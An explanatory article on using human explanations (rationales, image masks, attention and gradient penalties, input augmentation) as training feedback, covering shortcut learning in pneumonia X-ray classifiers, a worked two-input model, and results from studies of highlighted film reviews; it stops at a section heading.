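# Human explanations as training feedback: what they add to model accuracy and what they cost

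## What does it mean to train a model on human explanations, and why might it help?

To train a model on human explanations, people give it the right answer for each training example and some explanation of why that answer is right. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) list several names for this practice in their survey *Going Beyond XAI*, including explanation-guided learning, explanation supervision and attention supervision.

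For example, the US National Institutes of Health released about 112,000 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. A label such as "pneumonia" didn't show where in the lungs the disease was. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how 18 radiologists reviewed 30,000 of these X-rays. Wherever they saw a pale patch that could be pneumonia, they drew the smallest box that held all of it. The boxes were meant mainly for training programs that locate pneumonia, but they also show why an X-ray has its label, so they can be used as explanations when training an ordinary pneumonia classifier.

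Ordinary supervised training uses only the label. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turns an image into a probability of pneumonia. For each film, the training program measures how far the probability is from the label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, regardless of which part of the film produced the answer. Any rule that fits the labels will do, as Tao and Shokri (2025) point out in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, and there are usually many such rules. Running the same algorithm repeatedly on the same dataset can produce models that score about equally well but disagree on individual cases.

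### What counts as an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, define an explanation as whatever a person would supply if asked, "Why does data point x have label y?" That covers quite different kinds of data:

- Highlighted words. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to mark the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. "The romance was enchanting" was one of their examples. An explanation that marks the supporting parts of an input is a rationale.
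- Image masks. A mask is a rationale for an image: an outline, a box or a set of pixels. The pneumonia boxes are masks. So are the small squares that Tao and Shokri put round the beaks of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two birds that look alike except for the size of the beak.
- Recorded gaze. An eye tracker logs where a radiologist looks while reading a film, and the places where the eyes rest longest make a rough mask. Zaidan and colleagues had already suggested eye tracking as a way to collect rationales passively.
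- Task-wide rules. One instruction, such as "ignore the border", covers every example. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits and then trained a model to disregard the squares.
- Corrections to a model's own explanation. Ross and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and found that it treated "edu" as a sign of atheism. A person who sees this can strike the word out. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, call this explanation-based debugging.
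- Written reasons. Hartmann and Sonntag take an example from a dataset in which the model must say whether two sentences contradict each other. One sentence describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, and the other gives the child brown hair. The annotator's reason for "contradiction" is that a blond child would not have brown hair.

Written reasons can bring in outside knowledge, while highlights can only point at something already in the input, so researchers tend to prefer written reasons for tasks that need several steps of inference. Either kind can be wrong. Gao and colleagues warn that a roughly drawn boundary may cut off part of the object that matters. The radiologists who drew boxes around pneumonia sometimes disagreed, and 1,380 of the 4,527 films that three of them read had to go to another expert for a decision.

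### The credit-assignment argument

The case for collecting human explanations began with text. In a 2005 study, researchers asked annotators to pick out the features that mattered for a whole task. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues asked for less. Their annotators only had to mark the text that supported their decision about each document. Zaidan and colleagues presented this method as a new framework and introduced the word "rationale" for the marked text.

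Their classifier recorded which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks each review contained, while the label was a single yes or no. Many of those words could have been the reason for the label. Working out which ones were is the credit-assignment problem, and with labels alone the only way to solve it is to compare a great many reviews. They argue that a rationale narrows the search to a handful of phrases, so the model should need fewer examples.

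Ross and colleagues tested this on artificial images of 25 pixels, where either of two rules gave the right answer. One rule was about the colours of the four corners, and the other was about three pixels in the top row. The model needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy with labels alone, but fewer than 100 with an added penalty for relying on anything except the corners. But when the penalty was for relying on the corners, the model was less accurate than with labels alone until the training set was large enough, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

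Tao and Shokri found a smaller saving with simple drawings of foxes and cats, which differ in whether the head is triangular or round. They tested the trained models on pictures of only the triangle or circle. Training on 100 drawings with the distinguishing part of the head marked gave 81% accuracy, compared with 76% for 500 unmarked drawings. A small amount of marking helped a lot in this test, but the test pictures contained only the marked feature, which favors a model trained on the marks.

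This argument assumes that the model lacks the knowledge in the explanations, but a model already trained on a vast body of text or images may have learned that "enchanting" is praise. Hase and Bansal raised this doubt about language models, and found no improvement when they let a model look up human explanations on three existing datasets. On an artificial task they had designed so that explanations held information the model needed, accuracy rose from below 65% to above 95%. Explanations save data when they provide information the model could not easily have learned without them.

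### The shortcut argument

Explanations might also stop a model from relying on shortcuts, which more labels would not do. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network classified by position rather than shape, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere.

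In-distribution accuracy is measured on test data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data that differ from the training data, like the rearranged stars and moons. In-distribution accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned a shortcut or the intended rule, because both give the same answers on that data.

The same thing happens with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays pooled from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

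The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH films, so the hospital is a strong predictor of the label. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the pneumonia-free films came from the NIH, so this ranking correctly orders a random pair of one film with pneumonia and one without about 73% of the time. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, and counting half of them adds about 13 points. A network could also recognise the hospital from the film alone more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia model within each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

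More films from the same two hospitals would have had the same imbalance. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. A person knows that the hospital a film came from is not a sign of disease, and explanations are a way of getting that knowledge into training. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) defines a confounding feature as one "that a person would clearly rule out". In the digit experiment by Ross and colleagues, the shade of a grey square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, and test accuracy was 55%. Penalising reliance on the squares raised accuracy to about 96%, the level of a model trained and tested on ordinary digits.

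Newer medical models still have this problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Adding one disease shifted the predictions for unrelated diseases in every model tested, including large general-purpose X-ray models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. One suspected shortcut was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because a model can detect the treatment instead of the disease. The evidence for this shortcut is suggestive at best, since the AUC was only slightly higher with drains than without (0.840 against 0.812) and some of the drain labels were wrong.

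A mask can exclude a shortcut only if the shortcut lies outside the region it marks. A box around the pneumonia excludes a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, but a scanner's noise pattern covers the whole image, so some of it remains inside the box.

### Attribution maps, plausibility and fidelity

People have to estimate what a model relies on before they can correct it. The usual tool is an attribution map, a set of computed scores that estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Ross and colleagues used such a map on the digits with grey squares and found that the corner square had led the model to classify a 7 as a 3. Many training methods compare the map with the human explanation and penalise disagreement (an explanation loss). Others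 use the explanation to alter the training inputs, for instance by removing the background (rationale-based augmentation).

A saliency map can be good in two unrelated ways, plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what people marked. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked whether the highest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did in 57.5% of cases for the better of their two models, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark a single point. Fidelity is how well the map reflects what the model relies on. One way to test it is to erase the pixels with the highest scores. If the prediction hardly changes, the map has low fidelity.

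Suppose a pneumonia model bases its decisions on the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. A heatmap that highlights the marker is faithful to the model, even though it looks absurd to a radiologist. If the heatmap highlights the lung instead, it looks sensible but misrepresents how the model decides. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. This matters for training because a penalty on the heatmap may make it look more sensible without changing how the model decides.

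### Two comparisons

Explanations therefore succeed only if they raise accuracy above the label-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same examples without explanations. A better-looking map is not enough. Accuracy should be measured both where the training shortcut still works and where it doesn't, because the two results can move in opposite directions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested models on one set of images that kept the shortcut and another that assigned it at random. Several methods raised accuracy on the random set and lowered it on the other, as expected if the models had stopped using the shortcut. The models must also be tested without human help. Some methods give the model a person's explanation of the case it must classify, and such explanations often reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal note that the work of human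 labelling can then be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

Explanations must also help more than anything else the same money could have bought. Zaidan and colleagues hypothesized from the start that, in some situations, annotators' time is better spent marking rationales than labelling more examples. Because explained examples take longer to produce, a gain over the same number of unexplained examples is not enough to show this. The comparison has to hold time or money fixed.

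Besides collecting more labels, another alternative to explanations is to change the training data. Tao and Shokri argue that if the shortcut is already known, removing it from the data is simpler and works better than penalising the model for using it. The grey squares, for example, could be painted over. Zech and colleagues sampled their training films so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the model then did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals, without any explanations. But Indiana supplied only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to rule out a modest drop.

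## How is an explanation turned into a training signal?

Most methods add a second term to the quantity that training minimises. For one training example, the sum is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(a, m)

Here x is the input, y is its label and f(x) is the model's output. The label loss ℓ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The attribution map a gives part i of the input the score aᵢ. In the human explanation m, mᵢ is usually 1 if a person marked that part and 0 if not. The explanation loss D compares a with m. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the explanation loss counts, and λ = 0 gives the label-only baseline. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of this sum.

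Gao and colleagues allow a third term that favours maps with some general property, such as having few high scores, regardless of what people marked. Not every example needs an explanation, because training can drop the second term for examples without one. In the experiment with 25-pixel images, Ross and colleagues could switch a model from one rule to the other with masks on only 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, as long as every training batch included some of them.

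### A model with two inputs

A very small model shows what the second term does. The label y is +1 or −1. The true feature is x₁ = y, and the shortcut is x₂ = 2y. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the score by y gives a signed score, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The signed score is w₁ + 2w₂ for every training example.

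The standard label loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the signed score. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and moves each one in proportion to how quickly the loss falls as that weight rises. A small increase in w₁ raises s by the same amount, while an equal increase in w₂ raises it by twice as much. So w₂ moves twice as far at every step and is always twice w₁. This makes s equal to w₁ + 4w₁ = 5w₁, and the model gets every training example right.

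If the shortcut reverses at test time, so that x₂ = −2y, the signed score becomes w₁ − 2w₂ = w₁ − 4w₁ = −3w₁. The model then gets every answer wrong, even though it gives positive weight to a perfect feature, and longer training only increases its confidence in those wrong answers.

More labels from the same source would not help. Every new example also has x₂ = 2x₁, so it pushes the weights in the same 1:2 direction, and the average push does not depend on the number of examples. The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both give a signed score of 5 on every example, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

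A person who knows the task can say that only x₁ matters. If an input's attribution is the rate at which the model's score changes with that input, the attribution of x₂ is w₂. A squared penalty on attribution outside the mask therefore adds λw₂² to the loss.

How large λ has to be depends on what else is in the objective. With nothing but the label loss and the penalty, any positive λ works eventually. The push from the label loss fades as the signed score grows, but the penalty keeps pulling w₂ down, so w₂ shrinks towards zero while w₁ goes on rising. With a small λ this can take a very long time. Most training also includes weight decay, a small penalty β(w₁² + w₂²) on all the weights, and then there is an exact threshold. Let g be the rate at which the label loss falls as the signed score rises. At the minimum, the pushes on each weight balance:

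g = 2βw₁ and 2g = 2(β + λ)w₂

Their ratio is w₂/w₁ = 2β/(β + λ). The answers are right under the reversed shortcut when w₂ is less than half of w₁, that is, when λ > 3β.

| λ | w₂/w₁ | Signed score in training | Signed score with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5w₁ | −3w₁ |
| β | 1 | 3w₁ | −w₁ |
| 3β | 0.5 | 2w₁ | 0 |
| 9β | 0.2 | 1.4w₁ | 0.6w₁ |
| 99β | 0.02 | 1.04w₁ | 0.96w₁ |

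(The value of w₁ differs from row to row.) A penalty that is too weak changes the weights considerably without correcting any answers. At λ = β, the model relies on the shortcut half as much as before, relative to the true feature, but still gets every answer wrong.

Weight decay favours the shortcut because the shortcut is larger. Reaching a signed score of 1 with the true feature alone takes the weights (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1. The weights (0.2, 0.4) reach the same signed score, and their squares add up to only 0.2.

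### When the shortcut has exceptions

The argument that more labels never help depends on the shortcut agreeing with the label in every example. If even one training example had x₂ = −2y, then without weight decay and with enough training, w₁ would outgrow w₂ until the model got both kinds of example right.

Larger models can also fit every training example while still relying on a shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a linear model that had 300 inputs: a true feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, using the shortcut where it worked and memorising the exceptions from their noise. On test data where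 the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

Puli and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the shortcut is large enough, exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions. More labels bring more exceptions, so with a fixed number of inputs the last condition eventually fails. So "never" is too strong for an imperfect shortcut, although a network with millions of weights can memorise many exceptions.

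They also proposed a remedy that needs no explanations. It changes the label loss to push every example towards the same signed score. A model that relies on the shortcut has higher signed scores where the shortcut works than where it fails, so making the scores more equal reduces that reliance. This would not help the two-input model, which needs information from outside the labelled data because every choice of weights already gives all the training examples the same signed score.

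### When the penalised feature was genuine

Suppose the annotator was wrong, and x₂ is a real sign of the label that holds everywhere. At test time x₁ sometimes takes the value −y, perhaps because part of the image is blurred. The signed score in those cases is −w₁ + 2w₂, the negative of the score in the reversed-shortcut test. So the label-only model gets them right, with a signed score of 3w₁, and a model trained with any λ above 3β gets them wrong. If x₁ fails in one test case out of ten, such a penalty lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

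The penalty has the same threshold for repairing the model as for damaging it. The training data doesn't show which will happen, because that depends entirely on whether the person was right about x₂. Real tasks are less clear-cut, but the damage can still occur. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that several such methods lowered accuracy on X-rays when the training and test data had no difference to correct for.

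### Penalising attribution outside the mask

In a deep network no single weight belongs to the shortcut, so the penalty has to act on the attribution map. The method of Ross and colleagues, usually called Right for the Right Reasons, adds

λ · Σᵢ [ (1 − mᵢ) · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ ]²

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The program runs the image through the network, calculates how much the summed log probabilities would change if each pixel changed slightly, sets the result to zero inside the mask, and adds up the squares of what remains.

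They chose not to reward large gradients inside the mask because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because a model that is sure of its answer should have small gradients even for the features that matter. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the unmarked pixels, since human masks are often imprecise and a penalty still lets the model make some use of what the annotator missed.

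When a two-class model gives both classes equal probability, a small change that raises one log probability lowers the other by the same amount. The gradient of the sum over classes is then zero, whatever the model relies on, so the penalty acts mainly on confident predictions.

GradMask, a method for medical images, avoids this. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalise the gradient of the difference between the two class outputs:

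‖ (1 − m) · ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x ‖

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the outputs for "diseased" and "healthy", and the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares. They reason that a pixel which raises both outputs equally doesn't affect the decision, so it needn't be penalised. In the two-input model, where the score is the difference between the two outputs, this penalty is the size of w₂.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) describe a weakness of both methods in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, so the penalty can bring the gradient to zero at every training example and still leave the model sensitive to the shortcut between those examples. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane, where the horizontal position was the true feature and the vertical position was supposed to have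 no effect. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the two classes was vertical next to each training point, as intended, but curved everywhere else.

Heavy weight decay straightened the boundary by forcing the network to be smooth, but smoothing also weakens the response to the features that matter. In the two-input example, more weight decay required a larger λ, because a linear model is already as smooth as possible and weight decay only makes it rely more on the larger feature.

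### Aligning the map with the rationale

Any map that stays inside the mask satisfies a penalty on scores outside it. A stricter approach requires the map to resemble the human rationale, with high scores on the marked parts and low scores elsewhere. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of measuring this resemblance for text. Three of them show the range and can be compared on a short example. Suppose a person marks "dull" and "plodding" in "a dull, plodding film". Map A scores the four words 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Map B is the same except that it scores "plodding" 0.1.

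| Criterion | Formula | Loss for map A | Loss for map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | average of (aᵢ − mᵢ)² | 0.105 | 0.218 |
| Absolute error | average of \|aᵢ − mᵢ\| | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Ranking | sum over marked words of min(aᵢ/u − 1, 0)² | 0 | 0.25 |

In the ranking formula, u is the highest score of any unmarked word. Map A already satisfies the ranking criterion, because both marked words score above "film". Under the two error criteria, training continues to adjust the scores until both marked words score exactly 1 and the others exactly 0. Squared error has its largest gradient on "plodding", whose score is furthest from its target, while absolute error has a gradient of the same size on all four words.

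Strict matching can hurt because people either mark a word or don't, while the map scores each word on a continuous scale. "Dull" may be much better evidence than "plodding", and marking both doesn't mean they matter equally. Joshi and colleagues suggest that forcing every marked word to the maximum score makes a model overconfident about which words matter in new data, and that ranking may be too lax, since a marked word only has to score slightly higher than the unmarked ones.

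Their measurements only partly fit this. They trained models on short film reviews and tested them on long ones. When the map came from gradients multiplied by the input, accuracy was 90.0% with squared error, 95.5% with absolute error and 84.5% with ranking, compared with 89.8% for the label-only baseline. The drop with ranking may be chance, because each figure is an average of three runs and the ranking runs had a standard deviation of 10 points. With attention weights as the map, accuracy was between 95% and 97% for all three criteria. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, ranking scored highest of the three with the gradient map. Squared and absolute error have the same ideal map, so strictness can't explain the difference between them.

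Attention weights are a convenient map because many language models already compute them, so aligning them with the highlights needs no extra gradient step. The weights set how much the model draws on each word when it builds its representation of the text, but they may not show what the model relies on. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to answer questions about pictures. They tried supervising attention in early experiments and dropped it as ineffective.

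Strict matching causes more trouble with images, because the mask is often a box that includes background. Suppose a bird fills 50 pixels of a 100-pixel box, and a model gives full attribution to the bird and none to anything else. No map could be better, but absolute error still treats the other 50 pixels in the box as wrong, which pushes the model to use the background there. The cosine of the angle between map and mask, which Ying and colleagues use to measure alignment, is 0.71 out of 1 for this map, so a criterion based on it pushes the model in the same direction.

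Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, propose measuring only what share of the map's positive scores falls inside the box:

share = Σᵢ mᵢaᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢ⁺

where aᵢ⁺ is the score if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training maximises the share. The model in the bird example gets a perfect 100% and is free to choose what to use within the box. On two large sets of everyday photographs, this kept the maps on the objects themselves even though the boxes included background, while absolute error tended to spread them out. They also point out a flaw in a cross-entropy criterion from earlier work, which rewards attribution inside the mask but puts no explicit pressure on attribution outside it, so a model can satisfy it and keep the shortcut.

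### Changing the training inputs

All of these penalties are applied to a map, which may not reflect what the model does. Rationale-based augmentation instead uses the mask to edit the input, so it doesn't need a map. Zaidan and colleagues had earlier done something similar with text, deleting the highlighted phrases to make contrast examples. Ying and colleagues use two kinds of edited input.

One method keeps only the marked region of the input, replaces the rest with a neutral filler, and trains the model to give the edited input, x_fore, its usual label. This adds λ · ℓ(f(x_fore), y) to the loss. In the two-input model, the method adds copies of each example with x₂ = 0. The signed score of a copy is w₁, so only w₁ can reduce its loss. Once the model fits the complete examples well, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the copies, and w₁ becomes larger than w₂.

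The other removes the marked region and trains the model to be unsure. If x_back is what remains and there are K classes, the added term is

λ · Σₖ (1/K) · log( (1/K) / pₖ(x_back) )

This penalty is zero when the model gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a penalty of 0.51. In the two-input model, removing x₁ leaves a score of 2w₂y, which gives the two classes equal probability only if w₂ is zero. An earlier version of the idea trained the model to predict any class except the right one. A picture with no evidence in it gives no reason to rule out the right class, and Ying and colleagues train the model to be uncertain instead.

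Choosing the filler needs some care because the edit can itself become a clue. Cutting out a bird along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole, so Dembinsky and colleagues cover the object with a circle large enough to hide its shape. Viviano and colleagues randomly shuffle the pixels outside the mask each time, which destroys any pattern there without changing the overall brightness or adding a constant patch that the model could learn. Ying and colleagues tested several fillers and chose to replace every value with −1 only because it worked best.

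Training on the foreground alone also treats the mask as exact. The edited copies leave out evidence outside the mask, so if the annotator missed a genuine cue, the model can't learn it from them.

Heo and colleagues change the input less drastically. They keep the unmarked region but add noise to it, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. Random noise is the simple version. A more demanding one searches for the noise that does the most harm:

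ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε · (1 − m)), y)

where ε is the noise, the search covers every ε up to a fixed size, and α plays the role of λ. Because the noise can be large, this tests the model well away from each training example, which a gradient penalty doesn't.

Adding noise to the irrelevant region works less well when that region is large. Heo and colleagues analyze a case with D irrelevant inputs that all equal the label in training, and one relevant input that equals the label plus an error with variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input and 0.10 with ninety. Independent noise in ninety inputs averages out, so the model can still predict the label from them.

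The gradient penalty and worst-case noise complemented each other. Heo and colleagues placed a coloured patch next to handwritten digits. The patch's colour identified the digit in training but matched a different digit in the test. Accuracy was 15.1% with labels alone, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 67.6% with worst-case noise and 96.9% with both. The gradient penalty alone had suppressed the model's response to the patch, but also part of its response to the digit. Noise alone, at least in a closely related variant that they examined, had preserved the response to the digit without fully suppressing the response to the patch. On photographs of diseased and healthy leaves, accuracy for the worse of the two classes rose from 54.8% with labels alone to 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with worst-case noise. That test replaced the background of each picture with a flat colour, so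 it favoured any method that taught the model to ignore the background.

### Matching internal activations

ActDiff, the method that Viviano and colleagues introduced, also edits the image but compares what happens inside the network. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The program runs the original image and a copy with the background shuffled through the same network, and adds

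λ · ‖ h(x_masked) − h(x) ‖

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer. Viviano and colleagues chose a layer near the end, just before the final decision. If the background affects the activations there, the two lists differ and the loss rises. The label loss stops the network from taking the easy way out, which would be to produce the same activations for every image. In the two-input model, replacing x₂ with zero changes the score by 2w₂, so this is once more a penalty on w₂.

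Unlike a gradient penalty, ActDiff measures the effect of a large change in the background, and it does so without computing an attribution map. However, it controls only the activations at one layer, and only for the kind of change that the shuffling makes.

Viviano and colleagues tested ActDiff on small artificial images that contained either one cross or two. The training images also had a box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The sides were swapped in the validation and test images. The label-only model had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order. ActDiff learned to count the crosses. A model trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds, which is the simplest way to use a mask, also learned to do this. A variant of ActDiff adds a second network that is trained to detect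 from the activations whether the background was shuffled, while the main network is trained to prevent this. The variant also learned the task but was much harder to train.

### The engineering burden

Penalising a gradient means taking the gradient of a gradient. This is easy in the two-input model, because the gradient with respect to x₂ is w₂. In a deep network, the gradient at each pixel depends on nearly all the weights. The program runs the image forwards to get the prediction, works backwards to the pixels to get the map, and then works back through both calculations to find how each weight affects the map. Standard software does this automatically, but training this way takes more time and memory than ordinary training.

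Computing time limits which maps are practical. Ross and colleagues chose plain gradients partly for speed. On a laptop, a gradient map for a handwritten digit took 0.000045 seconds, while LIME, a popular method that runs the model on many altered copies of the input, took 1.54 seconds. Training needs a new map for every example on every pass through the data, so LIME was too slow. Ying and colleagues found that plain gradients also worked best among the attribution methods they compared for training. Photographs with several labelled objects need a map for each object, and Rao and colleagues reduce the computation by mapping only one object, picked at random each time.

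Augmentation and ActDiff avoid second gradients but run the network at least twice per example. Searching for the worst noise takes several gradient steps per example. Heo and colleagues describe this search as computationally demanding, and the less demanding alternative they tested scales poorly to large networks.

To choose λ, Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the label loss and the explanation loss are about the same size, which meant a λ of 1,000 for most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but when λ was much too high, the model ignored the labels and did no better than guessing. These values don't carry over to other methods, because each method measures attribution on a different scale. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, tried values from 0.05 to 1. They trained five models for each of five values, so one method on one dataset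 took 25 training runs, plus those for the baseline. Combining methods multiplies the choices. Ying and colleagues had to set five weights, the filler and the type of map. They adjusted the weights one at a time, which can miss good combinations.

Training may also be unstable. On the images of crosses, Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask both kept the model from relying on the box, but their training was erratic. They never performed as well as ActDiff, even after an automated search over values of λ from 0.0001 to 10.

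The hardest problem with λ is choosing its value. Developers normally pick the value that performs best on validation data, which is held out from the same source as the training data. In the two-input model, every λ gives 100% accuracy on such data and the loss is lowest at λ = 0, so this procedure would choose no penalty. Ross and colleagues warn about this, and their rule of balancing the two losses is a way to set λ without relying on validation accuracy.

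The alternative is validation data in which the shortcut fails. Viviano and colleagues could make such data because they had built the shortcuts themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues could too, but they picked λ by accuracy on the same randomised test images they used to report their results, so their gains are a best case. A hospital would have to collect and label films from somewhere else. It could also add some of those films to the training data. In the two-input model, a single labelled example with the shortcut reversed can have the same effect as the penalty.

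## Do highlighted words make text classifiers more accurate?

The best-known gain from highlighted words, and one of the oldest, comes from a study by Zaidan and colleagues. They used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, from a collection that left out middling ratings. One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 of the reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, usually seven or eight per review. The other 200 reviews were the test set.

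### Contrast examples

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine. Like the two-input model, it predicts from the sign of a weighted sum, here with one weight for each word in the review. Training minimizes the size of the weights plus a penalty for each training review whose signed score is below 1.

The highlights add a second requirement. For each highlighted phrase, the program makes a contrast example, which is the same review with that phrase deleted. The full review should look more clearly positive (or negative) than the version without the phrase, so training also asks for

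s(x) − s(v) ≥ μ

where s is the signed score, x is the original review, v is the contrast example and μ is a margin that the researchers tune on held-out data. Falling short of this margin has its own cost.

Suppose the highlighted phrase is "the romance was enchanting". The classifier only records which words occur, so deleting the phrase doesn't affect "the" and "was", which also occur elsewhere in the review. If "romance" does too, the original review x and the edited review v differ only in "enchanting". Apart from a correction for the review's length, "enchanting" must then have a weight of at least μ. With labels alone, the classifier could instead have given the weight to an actor's name that happened to be more common in positive reviews.

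With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which is about a third fewer errors. The difference was statistically significant, though it amounts to only about seven of the 200 test reviews. (Highlighting also roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators.)

A classifier trained on reviews without the highlighted phrases did worse than the label-only baseline, and one trained on only those phrases did even worse.

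The person who highlighted these reviews had also helped design the method, which might have made the highlights unusually suitable for it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore also collected highlights from other people. With 100 training reviews and a new training method, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points for each of four annotators.

### Automatic and random highlights

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, tested whether a person had to do the highlighting. They kept the film reviews and the contrast method but replaced the human highlights with three automatic kinds. The first used OpinionFinder, a program trained on news articles to find words that express opinions. The second used a list of about 8,000 words with their usual tone. In both cases, they highlighted whole sentences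 that contained an opinion word and whose tone matched the review's label. The third was a random quarter of the sentences. They also tried the automatic highlights on four sets of product reviews, which had no human highlights.

| Highlights used in training | Films | Books | DVDs | Videos | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56% | 80.20% | 80.95% | 82.40% | 87.40% |
| Random sentences | 90.00% | 82.05% | 82.10% | 84.15% | 88.00% |
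| OpinionFinder | 91.78% | 81.65% | 82.35% | 84.00% | 88.40% |
| Word list | 91.39% | 82.75% | 82.85% | 84.55% | 87.90% |
| Human | 91.61% | – | – | – | – |

On film reviews, the sentences OpinionFinder chose did as well as the human annotator's highlights, even though they overlapped with fewer than half of those highlights. Random sentences produced nearly half the gain that the human highlights did. On product reviews, random sentences did about as well as those chosen by more careful methods, although none of the gains on kitchen products was significant.

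Random sentences may help because of how the contrast method works. Dividing the extra requirement by μ turns it into an ordinary training example, a short review containing only the deleted words and carrying the same label as the whole review. Even a randomly chosen sentence therefore gives the classifier a short labelled text, with fewer words to share the credit for the label. This should help as long as most of the chosen sentences agree with the label. Yessenalina and colleagues point out that about 78% of the sentences in product reviews express an opinion, compared with about 25% in film reviews, so a random sentence from a product review is often a reasonable rationale.

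So some of the gain from human highlights probably came from the training method and would have appeared with almost any highlights. Much of the rest came from knowing which words express praise or blame, information that word lists already contained. The annotator may have added a little more. Combining human highlights with OpinionFinder brought accuracy to 92.50%, but that is only one or two more test reviews classified correctly than with OpinionFinder alone.

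A neural network later showed a similar pattern on the same reviews. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) got 86.0% accuracy from a plain network and 88.5% from one that learned how much weight to give each sentence without the highlights. Using the human highlights to train those weights raised accuracy to 90.0%, a gain of 1.5 points, or three more test reviews classified correctly.

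### Why matching the highlights more closely may not help

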